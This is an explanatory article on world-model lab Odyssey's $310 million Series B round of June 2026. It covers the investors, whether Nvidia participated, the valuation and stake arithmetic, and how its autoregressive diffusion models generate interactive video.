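# Odyssey's $310 million funding round of June 2026

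## What is a world model, and who founded Odyssey?

On 17 June 2026 Odyssey, an AI lab in Palo Alto, California, announced that it had raised $310 million from investors at a valuation of $1.45 billion. It also announced a deal with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Odyssey will run some of its work on Amazon's own AI chips and use AWS as its preferred, though not necessarily exclusive, cloud provider.

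Odyssey develops world models, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will change, including in response to what somebody does in it. It raised the $310 million in a Series B, which is usually the second large round in which a start-up sells shares to investors. Odyssey did not specify whether its $1.45 billion valuation is post-money, meaning that it includes the money just invested. If it is, the investors valued the company at $1.14 billion before their investment. Amazon's Trainium chips are accelerators, which are chips designed for the calculations of neural networks, like Nvidia's better-known GPUs.

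### Predicting the next state

In the technical sense a world model is a learned transition model. It estimates

p(next state | past states, action),

the probability of each possible next state of an environment, given the states so far and the action that someone takes now. "Learned" means that engineers do not write down the rules of motion. They show the network recordings and adjust its parameters until its predictions fit what came next.

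If a world model is predicting what happens when someone pushes a cup near the edge of a table, the states are successive views of the table and the action is the push. The model receives the views so far and the push, and produces the next view, in which the cup has slid a centimetre. It then treats that view as the newest state and predicts again, in a loop called a rollout, until the cup has tipped, fallen and landed. A new action can enter at any step, so if a user puts out a hand halfway through, the model predicts the cup landing in the palm. The model works with probabilities because the cup can crack or bounce after the same push.

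The formula uses more than one past state because a single view of a cup in mid-air does not show how fast it is falling. And if the viewer looks away during the fall, the model needs some record of it to show shards on the floor afterwards. Oliver Cameron, Odyssey's chief executive, illustrates this second point in *The Dawn of a World Simulator* (2025) with a bath that someone leaves running, where the water has to keep rising while nobody watches.

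Odyssey takes the term from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). David Ha, then at Google Brain, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA, built an agent for a simple car-racing game out of three parts. One network compressed each image into 32 numbers, called a latent. A second network predicted the next latent from the current latent, the steering and pedal inputs, and a running summary of earlier events. A tiny controller with 867 parameters, the part engineers call the policy, then chose the action. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the first two networks on 10,000 runs of random driving, without any information about the score.

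When the controller received only the compressed current image, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, averaging 632 ± 251 points over 100 tracks. When the controller also received the predictor's running summary, the average rose to 906 ± 21, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game. The test was small, with fewer than five million parameters in total and a car seen from above. But both runs compressed the images in the same way, so the gain came from the added information about what was likely to happen next.

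Ha and Schmidhuber's second experiment is closer to Odyssey's business. They fed the model's predictions back into it and trained a controller to dodge fireballs entirely inside this "dream" before moving it to the real game. They added the condition that the model must be "sufficiently accurate for its purpose, and complete enough for the problem at hand". A robotics company that trains machines in a learned simulation depends on the same condition, and much of the argument over Odyssey's price is about whether its models meet it.

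Both the idea and the phrase predate 2018. Ha and Schmidhuber presented their paper as a distillation of Schmidhuber's work from 1990 to 2015, and Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) already has the phrase "NN World Models" in a heading about learning. Their companion paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), places the idea within model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and also has a predictive model of its surroundings.

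### What a world model is not

Companies now use "world model" to mean several different things. Jeff Hawke, Odyssey's other founder and its chief technology officer, tried to define the term at a conference in London in June 2026. He keeps the 2018 sense and wants other names for related kinds of system, according to *From driving the world to dreaming it*, published by Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a venture firm that holds shares in Odyssey. The cup example shows how these kinds of system differ.

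A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. After "the cup slid off the table and", it will probably produce "smashed", because people have written many sentences about cups. Cameron's case for the company, as reported in The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup*, goes too far in claiming that world models capture physics, body language and dynamics that language models cannot. A good language model can work out that a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from table height, and Hawke mentions researchers who argue that language models contain "proxy world models" of their own. But a language model does not generate the fall as a series of views that a user can reach into and change.

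A video generator such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo can show the cup falling, as a finished clip. It works on all the frames together, so the frame in which the cup lands affects the frame in which it starts to slip. Cameron (2026) explains in *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max* that this rules out live interaction, because later frames would have to depend on actions the user has not yet taken. A world model has to be causal, which here means that each state depends only on earlier states and actions.

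The two systems differ in the order in which they work, which is little evidence of which one has learned more about cups. Odyssey's own work suggests that one kind is easy to convert into the other. It made Starchild-1, a model that generates sound along with the picture, by converting an all-at-once network into one that runs step by step, according to Air Street Press' *Odyssey raises $310M Series B for world models*.

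Another kind of model represents a scene's three-dimensional structure, which Hawke classes as "spatial intelligence". Marble, made by the start-up World Labs, generates a 3D world from a picture or a line of text. Users can explore that world without a time limit and, as World Labs' *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* describes, export it as Gaussian splats, clouds of soft coloured blobs that together depict a scene from any angle. The cup in such a world has a shape and a position, and a user can walk round it, but the geometry alone does not determine where the cup goes after a push. Somebody has to add a physics engine or an animation for that.

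Hawke also distinguishes the world model from the policy, which decides whether to catch the cup. Headlines tend to treat the two as one. Popa's (2026) article on Odyssey's October 2026 model is titled *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base*, but in two of the main demonstrations, with a humanoid robot and a car, engineers had trained a separate control policy on top of the model.

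### From driverless cars to Odyssey

A driverless car has to act on a forecast. NVIDIA's *How Cosmos 3 Helps Physical AI Think Before It Acts*, which promotes a competing world model, gives the standard example of a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. A car that only registers where people are now will often brake too late. The car also has to forecast the effects of its own behaviour. If it edges into the next lane, the driver behind may slow down or close the gap, and the car needs some estimate of both before it moves. The transition model provides this forecast, with the car's manoeuvre as the action.

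Both founders spent years on this problem. Cameron was chief executive of Voyage, a self-driving start-up, and later a vice president at Cruise, the robotaxi company. Hawke, who has an Oxford doctorate in AI, joined the British company Wayve as a founding engineer and became a vice president there, according to Odyssey's *Build something magical with us* and Air Street's accounts, taken together. Wayve taught cars to drive end to end, using data to train one network to do what other companies divided among hand-built modules. Cameron and Hawke connected through Air Street, which had been involved with Wayve from the start and invited Cameron to speak at its London conference in 2023. They spent a long stretch of time together in person during that visit and started Odyssey late that year.

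Cameron gives the company's current account of its origin in *Our $325M Fundraise to Accelerate World Simulation* (2026): the driving systems had learned physics, causality and human behaviour "from the narrow perspective of the roadway", and the founders set up Odyssey in 2023 to do the same for everything else. The total in the title is slightly higher than the one in the press release.

Odyssey launched in July 2024 with a different business, making film tools. Cameron told Fortune (2024) that a film on the scale of *Avatar*, which took hundreds of visual-effects artists and more than a decade, might one day need five people, six months and $50,000. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, sits on the board. Odyssey planned four specialised models, for geometry, materials, lighting and motion, which Air Street Press' *Our investment in Odyssey* praised as an alternative to "one model to rule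 them all".

That plan fits badly with the two lessons Hawke now draws from self-driving, that a simple model trained purely from data "almost always wins" and that narrow models seldom keep their lead. In 2024 the founders stressed a different lesson from the same careers. Cameron (2024), in *A new frontier for generative models*, argued that driverless cars had worked because companies gathered huge amounts of sensor data on real streets, and that a model that generates worlds would need the same. More than 90% of Odyssey's technical staff had worked on self-driving cars. That background explains much of how Odyssey works, but one general model that predicts the next state seems to have become the company's central idea only in 2025.

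By June 2026 Odyssey employed about 55 people in Palo Alto, London and Zurich, according to The Next Web's *Odyssey took Nvidia's money* (2026). It had by then recruited well beyond the car industry. The company's announcement lists people who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini and Veo, Tesla's driving software, and Wayve's world model, GAIA. Some of the press, including The Decoder, calls the company "Odyssey ML", but it calls itself Odyssey. The longer name probably comes from its former web address and from the handle odysseyml, under which Cameron introduced the company in a post that Tom's Guide's *Meet Odyssey* reproduced.

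### Are they "3D world models"?

The Decoder's headline calls Odyssey's products "3D world models", and The Next Web refers to "persistent 3D environments". Both phrases describe Odyssey's work in 2024 better than what investors funded in 2026.

Geometry was one of the four original models. In November 2024 Cameron announced that staff would carry cameras and laser scanners through forests and streets to capture places in three dimensions, and that Odyssey was developing its own format for storing them. Polygon meshes, the faceted surfaces of ordinary computer graphics, are quick to render and easy to edit, but they handle hair and leaves poorly and do not suit generative networks. Splats handle fur well but large flat surfaces, such as a table, badly. Odyssey wanted a format with the strengths of both. Explorer, the system it presented in December, used splats, and Odyssey's *World Models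 for Film, Gaming, and Beyond* describes how a user could load an Explorer scene into the game engine Unreal and edit it by hand. As that title shows, at the end of 2024 Odyssey used "world model" for the kind of system that Hawke now calls spatial intelligence and distinguishes from world models.

The change came with Odyssey-1 in May 2025. *Introducing Odyssey-1* (Cameron, 2025) defines a world model as an "action-conditioned dynamics model" that predicts the next state "in the form of a video frame". When a user pressed a key, the model sent back a new frame in as little as 40 milliseconds. Odyssey-2 Max, from April 2026, also produces video and computes in latents, which are compressed numerical forms of the frames. Neither model's post describes an underlying mesh or cloud of splats. Hawke calls the product a "general-purpose neural simulator", and Air Street Press describes it as an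 interactive stream of pixels.

Depth is therefore implicit in these models. The cup looks nearer than the wall and shifts against it as the viewpoint moves because cups and walls behave that way in the training video, but no file stores the distance between them. In a splat scene the cup automatically keeps its shape from every side, whereas a frame-by-frame model has to get the shape right in each picture and can fail. Cameron likened Odyssey-1 to "a glitchy dream". One of the physics tests on which Odyssey reports scores for Odyssey-2 Max includes consistency between views, which would hardly need testing if the model stored the geometry. Agora-1, a multiplayer model, is a partial exception because it keeps a shared game state separate from the pictures each player sees. Networks learn both parts, though, and nobody builds the scene by hand.

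Odyssey gave up 3D scenes, which film and game studios can measure, edit and reuse. In exchange it got models that can learn from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than laser scans, and that can show water, crowds and other moving things. It also took on a running cost. A studio could open a finished Explorer scene in its usual software, but Odyssey-1 had to compute every frame on clusters of Nvidia accelerators for as long as somebody was watching, so each new user adds to the company's need for chips.

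## Who invested how much, and was Nvidia among them?

Natural Capital, a venture capital firm, led the Series B round. Odyssey has disclosed the total but not how much any single investor paid. Nvidia had invested in Odyssey in February 2026 and probably took part in this round too. However, Odyssey's press release did not mention Nvidia, and at least one news outlet reported that the company did not invest this time.

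In that press release, Odyssey named six investors in the $310 million round (about €267 million): Natural Capital, Amazon, AMD Ventures (the chipmaker's investment arm), GV (formerly Google Ventures), the Swedish investment group EQT, and In-Q-Tel (IQT), a fund with links to US intelligence agencies. The list ended with "and others".

A lead investor normally negotiates the share price and main terms, which the other investors then accept. It often, but not always, invests the most. Jay Zaveri, a general partner at Natural Capital, called Odyssey the firm's "largest investment to date". That compares the investment only with Natural Capital's earlier ones, so Amazon may have invested more. The Decoder wrongly attributed the whole $310 million to Amazon and the venture arms of Nvidia and AMD, omitting Natural Capital.

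Press coverage also differs on whether Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Elad Gil, a prolific start-up investor, put money into this round. Both already held shares. Odyssey listed them in a separate sentence, as existing investors whom the new ones "join", together with Garry Tan of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and three other technology executives. Dotson (2026), in *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*, wrote that the same six people "also joined the round". Kalita, reporting for Reuters, placed Dean and Tan "alongside" the participants, which leaves unclear whether they took part. InvestGame, a site that covers games investment, wrote that the existing individual investors had maintained their positions, which could mean either that they kept the shares they had or that they bought enough new ones to keep their percentages. Dotson's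 version looks like a loose paraphrase of the press release, and nobody has published evidence that Dean or Gil added money in June.

### Earlier rounds

Odyssey had raised little before 2026. InvestGame lists a $9 million seed round, announced in July 2024, from GV, the venture firm DCVC and Air Street Capital. Air Street Press dates Air Street's investment, the first in the round, to late 2023. In November 2024 Cameron announced an $18 million Series A. EQT Ventures led it, and GV and Air Street invested again.

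The two earlier rounds raised $27 million in total, and the Series B raised more than eleven times as much. Of the six investors named in the June press release, GV had backed Odyssey since the seed round and EQT since the Series A. The other four, Natural Capital, Amazon, AMD Ventures and In-Q-Tel, do not appear in the earlier announcements.

The $27 million is a minimum because it leaves out an investment of unknown size. On 12 February 2026, *Odyssey Announces Investment from NVentures and Samsung Next* (Cameron, 2026) reported new money from NVentures, Nvidia's venture capital arm, and from a venture arm of Samsung. It gave no amount, valuation or name for the round. InvestGame's total of $337 million for all disclosed funding is $27 million plus $310 million, so it includes nothing for the February investment.

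The Next Web wrote in June that NVentures had backed Odyssey's Series A "just four months ago". NVentures did invest then, but Odyssey had announced its Series A fifteen months earlier, in November 2024. The mistake may have come from a funding database. InforCapital lists NVentures and Samsung Next as investors in the Series A alongside EQT Ventures, probably because whoever compiled the entry added the two new names to the latest round on file. The entry also contradicts itself about the $9 million round of July 2024. Its text says Odyssey "reached Series A stage" with that round, but its table classes the round as seed.

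The February post shows that Nvidia had invested in Odyssey four months before the Series B. NVentures and Samsung Next could in principle have bought Series A shares late, as an extension of that round, but Odyssey has never described the deal that way.

### Did Nvidia take part in June?

Nvidia's February investment did not commit it to investing again. The evidence that it sat out this round is its absence from published lists of investors. Odyssey did not name Nvidia in the press release, and neither did Kalita in the Reuters report. Air Street, a shareholder with reason to know, also left Nvidia off the list it published about a week later. The Next Web wrote outright that Nvidia was "nowhere in the Series B" and presented the round as a sign that even Nvidia's own start-ups were turning to its rivals.

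But these accounts all follow Odyssey's announcement closely, so they are not independent of one another. Odyssey ended its list with "and others", but The Next Web treated a partial list as complete.

On the same day, The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reported that Amazon had joined the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD in the round. The Decoder reported the same and credited the Financial Times. Both reports probably come from the Financial Times, since The Irish Times often republishes its articles and both outlets call the company "Odyssey ML", a name that Odyssey did not use in its press release. But the Financial Times seems to have had information from outside the press release. Its reporter may have heard about Nvidia's part from an investor or from Odyssey, or may have seen NVentures on a list of Odyssey's backers and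 assumed that it had invested again.

Odyssey's web page about the round makes a simple mix-up less likely. Cameron now lists NVIDIA there as a participant in the Series B, along with Amazon, AMD and an investor called Axiom, which he does not describe further. He names Dean, Gil and the other earlier backers in a separate sentence. Odyssey knows who bought its shares, so its list is stronger evidence than any newspaper's.

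Odyssey lists Nvidia among its backers in a job advertisement, but this is not evidence that Nvidia joined the June round, since its February investment alone would justify the listing. AMD's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), published a notice naming the four lawyers who advised AMD on the deal, but there is no similar record of Nvidia's part.

Nvidia was probably an investor in the Series B. Odyssey now counts it as one, a newspaper reported it on the day, and nobody with first-hand knowledge has denied it. It is not known how much Nvidia invested or whether it put in any new money in June.

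### From $310 million to $325 million

The web page that names Nvidia also gives a higher total, $325 million, at the same valuation of $1.45 billion. The evidence suggests that this was not an original figure that Odyssey later lowered, even though the page is dated 8 June 2026, nine days before the announcement.

Dotson's article of 17 June linked the words "raised $310 million" to Odyssey's page about the round, so the page was public that day and Dotson was using it as the source for the lower number. The notice from Latham & Watkins, published on 26 August, is more telling. Much of it matches Cameron's page almost word for word, including a mention of investors who work as researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs, which was not in Odyssey's press release. Yet the law firm gave the total as $310 million and named neither Nvidia nor Axiom.

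Latham & Watkins also listed the names in the same order Air Street had used in June: Amazon, GV, AMD, EQT and IQT. Odyssey puts AMD ahead of GV in both the press release and the current page. The simplest explanation is that Air Street and the law firm both copied an earlier version of the page that gave the amount as $310 million and did not mention Nvidia. The date of 8 June would then be left over from a draft, or from an announcement that Odyssey first planned for that day.

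Odyssey therefore seems to have changed the page after 17 June without changing its date. If the lawyers copied the text shortly before they published it, the change came after late August, but they may have copied it in June and waited to publish it. Popa still gave the figure as $310 million in an article for The Next Web on 8 October, but this is weak evidence about the page because Popa linked the figure to the outlet's own June article. Odyssey does not appear to have announced an enlarged round, so the change could have come any time between mid-June and early December.

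The most ordinary explanation for the extra $15 million is a second closing. Start-ups often collect most of a round on one day, then let a few more investors buy in on the same terms over the following weeks or months. Axiom and Nvidia are the two names that appeared with the new total, so the extra money may be theirs. This would also fit the newspaper report of 17 June if Nvidia had agreed to invest by then but had not yet signed or paid.

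Odyssey may also have named Nvidia because of the February investment. Investors sometimes pay a start-up in advance, through a convertible note or a SAFE, and receive their shares only in its next round, at a price that depends on what the new investors pay. If NVentures did this in February, its money turned into shares in June, and Odyssey could fairly name Nvidia as a participant although Nvidia had paid nothing since. This would explain why Cameron announced the February money without a valuation or the name of a round. But Samsung Next invested at the same time and is not on the current list, and an advance from NVentures would not account for Axiom. No published document shows which explanation is right.

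The difference matters little for Odyssey's finances, since $15 million buys about 1% of the company at a valuation of $1.45 billion. It matters more for interpreting the round, because The Next Web's account of a start-up abandoning Nvidia depends on Nvidia not having invested.

### What share of the company the money bought

The size of the investors' stake depends on whether the $1.45 billion includes the new money. If it does, the valuation is post-money and their share is

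new money ÷ valuation = $310 million ÷ $1,450 million = 21.4%.

If $1.45 billion was instead the value before the round, the company was worth $1.76 billion after it, and investors bought 17.6% of it for $310 million.

| Amount raised | What the $1.45 billion covers | Value before the round | Series B investors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $310 million | Includes the new money | $1.14 billion | 21.4% |
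| $325 million | Includes the new money | $1.125 billion | 22.4% |
| $310 million | Excludes the new money | $1.45 billion | 17.6% |
| $325 million | Excludes the new money | $1.45 billion | 18.3% |

Odyssey has not said whether the $1.45 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. The Irish Times reported that it included the new capital, and InvestGame called it post-money. The Irish Times report carries some weight because it seems to contain information from outside the press release. The post-money reading is more likely, and 21.4% is the best single estimate of the stake sold in the round as Odyssey announced it.

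If Axiom and Nvidia paid the same price per share as everybody else, their $15 million should have raised the post-money valuation from $1.45 billion to $1.465 billion, and the Series B investors would together own 22.2%. Despite the higher total, Odyssey kept the valuation at $1.45 billion. It may have rounded the figure or left it unchanged when it edited the page. Or the $1.45 billion may already have included the full $325 million in June, with the last $15 million still to come.

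These percentages are the combined stake of all the Series B investors, including the "others" whom Odyssey did not name. They count only the shares bought in this round, so GV and EQT own more in total than their part of the 21.4%. The value before the round assumes that Odyssey issued new shares for all of the money. In some large rounds, founders or employees sell some of their own shares to the incoming investors and keep the money, but Odyssey has not mentioned any such sales.

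Earlier shareholders who bought no new shares were left with a smaller percentage of a company that had far more cash. A 10% stake, for example, would have fallen to about 7.9%. To keep a 1% stake, an individual such as Dean or Gil would have had to invest $3.1 million, or 1% of the new money. If InvestGame meant that the individual investors had kept their percentages, they did put in more money, though probably not enough to change who controls the company.

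### What Odyssey has not disclosed

Without individual amounts, nobody outside the deal can tell whether Amazon is a major or minor owner of Odyssey. Each 1% of the company cost $14.5 million, and the published facts are consistent with Amazon having invested $145 million for a tenth of the company or $5 million for about a third of 1%.

Odyssey has not announced any new board members. A lead investor in a round of this size often asks for a seat, and a large corporate investor sometimes settles for an observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote. Neither Odyssey nor Natural Capital mentioned such an arrangement in the press release. Odyssey has also not disclosed the rights attached to the new shares. Venture investors commonly obtain a liquidation preference, which entitles them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold.

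Of the missing details, the form of payment most directly affects what Odyssey can do with the round. A cloud company can pay for shares partly in credits, which let the recipient use its computers free of charge up to a certain value. Odyssey announced Amazon's investment together with the cloud agreement, and Cameron said in the press release that the round "provides the compute, infrastructure, and partners" for its research, though he may have meant only that the money would pay for computing. If, for example, Amazon had invested $100 million and paid half of it in credits, Odyssey would have $260 million to spend freely and $50 million that it could use only at AWS.

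## How do Odyssey's models turn video and commands into a simulation?

Odyssey-2 Max, which the company introduced in April 2026 as its largest model yet, generates simulations with an autoregressive diffusion transformer. An autoregressive model generates a sequence one step at a time, with each step depending only on earlier ones. A diffusion transformer is a neural network that produces an image or video by removing noise in several steps. Odyssey kept this design for Odyssey-3 in October, according to 杨's *Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场* (2026). World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model of the same type.

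In the announcement of Odyssey-2 Max, Cameron describes each main design feature in a sentence or two, without equations. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) gives far more detail about a research model built mostly at Odyssey. The researchers started from Wan2.1, a public video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. Academic groups have used the same generator to develop ways to produce video in real time, and their papers explain methods that Odyssey only names.

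### One frame, step by step

Suppose a cup is sliding towards the edge of a table in a running simulation, and the user types that a hand catches it.

A 720p picture has 921,600 pixels, each with three colour values, so an encoder first compresses the opening picture or video into latents. The network that predicts what happens next works on these latents instead of pixels. In Güzel and colleagues' model, one latent frame represents four frames of video. Odyssey has not published the ratio for Odyssey-2 Max. After the opening, the simulation runs on its own output, which needs no encoding because the model generates it as latents.

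An encoder turns the user's command into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the command's meaning. Güzel and colleagues, whose model simulates Minecraft, wrote the player's actions as short texts and converted them with an existing text encoder. Odyssey-2 Max accepts any kind of input that an encoder can turn into an embedding. It applies the embedding separately to each latent it generates, so the hand can start to appear in the next latent.

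The model then starts the next latent as random noise and removes the noise in a few passes, using the command and the earlier latents in each pass. A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels, and the server streams them to the user's screen.

Finally, the server adds the new latent to the history through a store called the KV cache. A transformer divides each latent into patches, and each patch in the new latent gathers information from patches in the old ones through a process called attention. The network computes a key and a value for each old patch, both of which are lists of numbers. The key determines how relevant the patch is to another one, and the value is the information it passes on. In a causal model, later events can't change an old patch's key and value, so the server computes them once and keeps them in the cache. Without the cache, the network would have to process the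 whole history again for every new latent.

### Why a finished clip cannot respond

A model like Odyssey-2 Max treats the probability of a whole video as a product of smaller predictions:

p(x¹, …, xᴺ | a¹, …, aᴺ) = p(x¹ | a¹) × p(x² | x¹, a¹, a²) × … × p(xᴺ | x¹, …, xᴺ⁻¹, a¹, …, aᴺ)

Here xⁱ is frame i, aⁱ is the action the user takes just before it, and N is the number of frames. *Causal Forcing* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the same product without the actions. Each factor conditions frame i only on earlier frames and on actions the user has already taken. The model can therefore generate and show the cup at the table's edge before the user decides whether to send a hand.

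A clip generator such as Sora estimates the left-hand side all at once, so it finishes every frame at the same time and needs every action at the start. *Introducing Odyssey-2* (Cameron, 2025) says that most such models take one to two minutes to generate five seconds of footage. Faster chips would shorten the wait, but the model would still need actions that the user has not yet chosen.

Many "real-time" models work roughly by generating very short clips one after another and letting the user intervene between them. Güzel and colleagues' model generates video in chunks of three latent frames, which cover 12 frames of video, or 0.6 seconds of play. A command that arrives just after a chunk has begun has to wait for the next one. *Causal Forcing++* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists this chunk-by-chunk response, along with the time each chunk takes to compute, among the main reasons existing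 methods fall short of real interaction.

### How noise becomes a picture

Odyssey-2 Max learned to remove noise through flow matching. Engineers take a latent from a real video, mix it with noise, and train the network to predict the direction from the noise to the real latent. The mixture is

x_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τx

and training adjusts the network to make this error as small as possible, averaged over many examples:

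‖v_θ(x_τ, τ, h, a) − (x − ε)‖²

- x is the clean latent from the real video.
- ε is random noise of the same size.
- τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture, from pure noise at 0 to the clean latent at 1.
- x_τ is the resulting noisy latent.
- h is the history, meaning the earlier latents, and a is the embedding of the action.
- v_θ is the network's prediction, and θ stands for its parameters.
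- The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences between the prediction and the right answer.

The correct direction is x − ε because the mixture changes at that rate as τ grows. If one number in the clean latent x is 0.8 and the noise ε is −0.4, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and the direction is 1.2. Moving in that direction for the remaining half gives 0.2 + ½ × 1.2 = 0.8, the clean value.

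To generate a new latent, for which there is no known x, the model starts with pure noise, predicts a direction, moves part of the way, and predicts again from the new position. It needs several steps because training with squared error teaches the network to predict the average of all the answers that fit its input. If a cup could either crack or bounce, the first prediction is an average of the two, which is a blur. A small step moves the mixture slightly towards one outcome, so the next prediction can be more definite.

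Cameron says only that Odyssey-2 Max uses flow matching on continuous latents. The formula is the standard one, and Güzel and colleagues trained with a version that runs from clean to noisy, which reverses the sign. Odyssey could instead have built each picture from a fixed list of codes, much as a language model builds a sentence from tokens, but rejected that because a fixed list limits how much detail a picture can have.

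### Fewer steps through distillation

Every denoising step requires a full pass through the network, so a video of K chunks with N steps each takes K × N passes (*TGuide*, 2026). Two minutes of video in 0.6-second chunks makes 200 chunks. With 48 steps per chunk, a number Zhao and colleagues give for an undistilled model, the network runs 9,600 times, compared with 800 times at four steps per chunk.

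A network trained to take 48 small steps produces poor pictures if it takes four big ones instead. Engineers therefore use distillation, training a "student" network to reach in a few steps what a slower "teacher" network reaches in many. The best teachers are clip generators, which use future frames as well as past ones, and Zhu and colleagues proved that this causes trouble for a causal student, which receives only the past frames and the current noisy picture. Suppose two of the teacher's clips contain the same noisy picture of a cup at the table's edge. In one clip a hand then catches the cup, and in the other the cup falls. The teacher used those later frames when it cleaned up the picture, so the cup may end up tilted differently in each. The student cannot determine the tilt from its inputs, so it learns to produce a blurred average.

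To fix this, they first convert the clip generator into a slow causal model, then use that model as the teacher for the fast student. The resulting model scored 19.3% higher than Self Forcing, the best earlier method, on a measure of how much motion the videos contain and 16.7% higher on following instructions, with the same training budget and at the same speed.

Zhao and colleagues, from largely the same group, then generated one latent frame at a time in only two steps. Quality was about the same as with three-frame chunks and four steps (0.1 points higher on VBench, a common test of generated video), and the delay before the first frame halved. They also cut the accelerator time needed to prepare the student on 80,000 training videos from 11,600 hours to about 2,900.

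Odyssey has to make the same conversion. Odyssey-2 began as a model that used both past and future frames, and Odyssey made it causal through several stages of training. In *Introducing Starchild-1*, Cameron (2026) uses the term causal distillation for the similar conversion behind that model. Odyssey-2 Max needs "a small number" of denoising steps, but Odyssey has not disclosed the exact number or the distillation method.

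### How much of the past the model can use

The KV cache grows with every latent, and attention to a longer history takes more time, so a model that has to keep up with a live user cannot keep attending to every latent in full. The simplest solution is a sliding window. The model in *Test-Time Noise Guided Adaptation for Realistic Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) keeps the last 21 latent frames and discards older ones, which lets it run without a time limit. Güzel and colleagues use a window of the same length, which covers 4.2 seconds at four video frames per latent and 20 frames per second. If the user looks away from the cup for five seconds, no frame in the window shows where it was.

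Odyssey-2 Max combines local and global context. In general, local attention covers the recent latents in full, which preserves texture and smooth motion, while global attention reaches much further back. To reduce computation, usually only some layers use global attention, or older latents are stored in a coarser form. Odyssey has not explained how its model divides context between local and global attention.

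According to the announcement, Odyssey's version of the KV cache made it possible to train on sequences up to 20 times longer than in earlier work, "with full backpropagation". Backpropagation traces an error back to the parameters responsible for it. If it covers the whole sequence, an error in the last frame can be used to correct how the network handled the first. Cameron argued in December 2025 that a model will learn to keep track of a bath filling in another room if engineers build in a separate memory, or if the training sequences are long enough to include both the tap being turned on and the bath overflowing. Odyssey-2 Max seems to rely on longer sequences. Odyssey does not name the earlier work, but if that work used sequences of four or five seconds, Odyssey's longest would last about 80 to 100 seconds, which is less than the several minutes a bath takes to fill.

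### Three stages of training

Odyssey trained Odyssey-2 Max in three stages. In the first, the network learned how scenes change by training on a large amount of general video, with no information about commands. It could learn at this stage that cups fall and liquid spreads.

In the second stage, the model learned to respond to actions and other task-specific signals. This requires video with a record of what somebody did, which is much scarcer than ordinary video. The success of this stage is also easy to overestimate, because a model can produce a convincing picture without following the command. For example, a model that Güzel and colleagues trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft often froze or lagged behind when the player turned the camera.

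The third stage trained the model to stay stable over long rollouts. This is necessary because ordinary training differs from use. In teacher forcing, a common method, the network predicts each new latent from a clean history taken from real video. In use, the history is the model's own slightly flawed output, which was not part of its training.

The academic papers offer one solution, called Self Forcing. According to Zhao and colleagues, it makes the student generate a whole stretch of video from its own earlier frames during training. Two other networks then compare the result with real video, and the difference between their estimates shows how the student should change. Because these networks assess a finished stretch and do not specify each frame, they can use past and future frames without causing the blur that Zhu and colleagues identified. Odyssey's description of its third stage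 fits this kind of method, but it would fit others too. The company has not said at which stage the distillation takes place.

### Why small errors add up

A toy calculation shows why long rollouts are hard. Odyssey lists Odyssey-2 Max as able to generate for "120+ seconds". At an assumed 25 frames per second, 120 seconds is 3,000 frames. Suppose that each frame keeps 99.9% of the fidelity of the one before. After two minutes the share left is

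0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. With 99.99% per frame, it would be 74%. This is an illustration, not a measurement of any Odyssey model. Fidelity is not a single number, and real errors do not simply multiply. A well-trained network can correct a small flaw in the next frame, while a flaw that takes the picture outside anything in the training data can grow much faster than in the calculation.

Cameron described this second possibility when Odyssey-1 came out in May 2025, and pointed out that it affects language models less because text has far fewer possible states. A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, so a slightly wrong calculation usually still produces the right token, whereas a slight error in a continuous latent remains. Odyssey's choice of continuous latents therefore gives it finer pictures but makes its simulations somewhat less stable.

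The calculation also shows why speed and stability conflict. A model that generates 12 frames at a time needs only 250 steps for the same two minutes, and if each step kept 99.9%, 78% would be left at the end. Smaller chunks and fewer denoising passes make a simulation more responsive, but smaller chunks require more steps and fewer passes increase the error in each step. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice when they cut both without preparing the student properly, and the model nearly collapsed. A company that wants quick reactions therefore has to make each prediction more accurate to get the same running time.

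### From Odyssey-1 to Odyssey-2 Max

Odyssey's later models have worked to about the same time limit as Odyssey-1. At best, Odyssey-1 took 40 milliseconds to show a new frame after a key press, which corresponds to 25 frames per second. That time included sending the signal to a server, running the model and sending the picture back. If a model generates one frame at a time in four denoising passes, each pass must take less than 10 milliseconds to fit within 40 milliseconds, because decoding and the network also take time. Odyssey gave the top speed as 30 frames per second, or one every 33 milliseconds, which is possible if the server starts on the next frame while the last one is still being sent.

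Odyssey-1 achieved stability by specializing in a small set of places. After training on general video, it trained further on dense footage of those places, and it could then run for five minutes or more. Odyssey lists a shorter time for Odyssey-2 Max, "120+" seconds, but that figure is only a minimum. The later models had the harder task of staying stable in any scene a user might describe.

| Model | Introduced | Time per frame | Main changes |
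|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey-1 | May 2025 | As little as 40 ms | Responds to keys, touch and joystick in a small set of places |
| Odyssey-2 | October 2025 | 50 ms (20 frames per second) | General scenes, with text commands while the video runs |
| Odyssey-2 Pro | January 2026 | About 45 ms (22 frames per second) | Larger network, more data, 720p picture, access for outside developers |
| Odyssey-2 Max | April 2026 | "Real time", no figure published | About three times the parameters of Odyssey-2 Pro and ten times the training computation |

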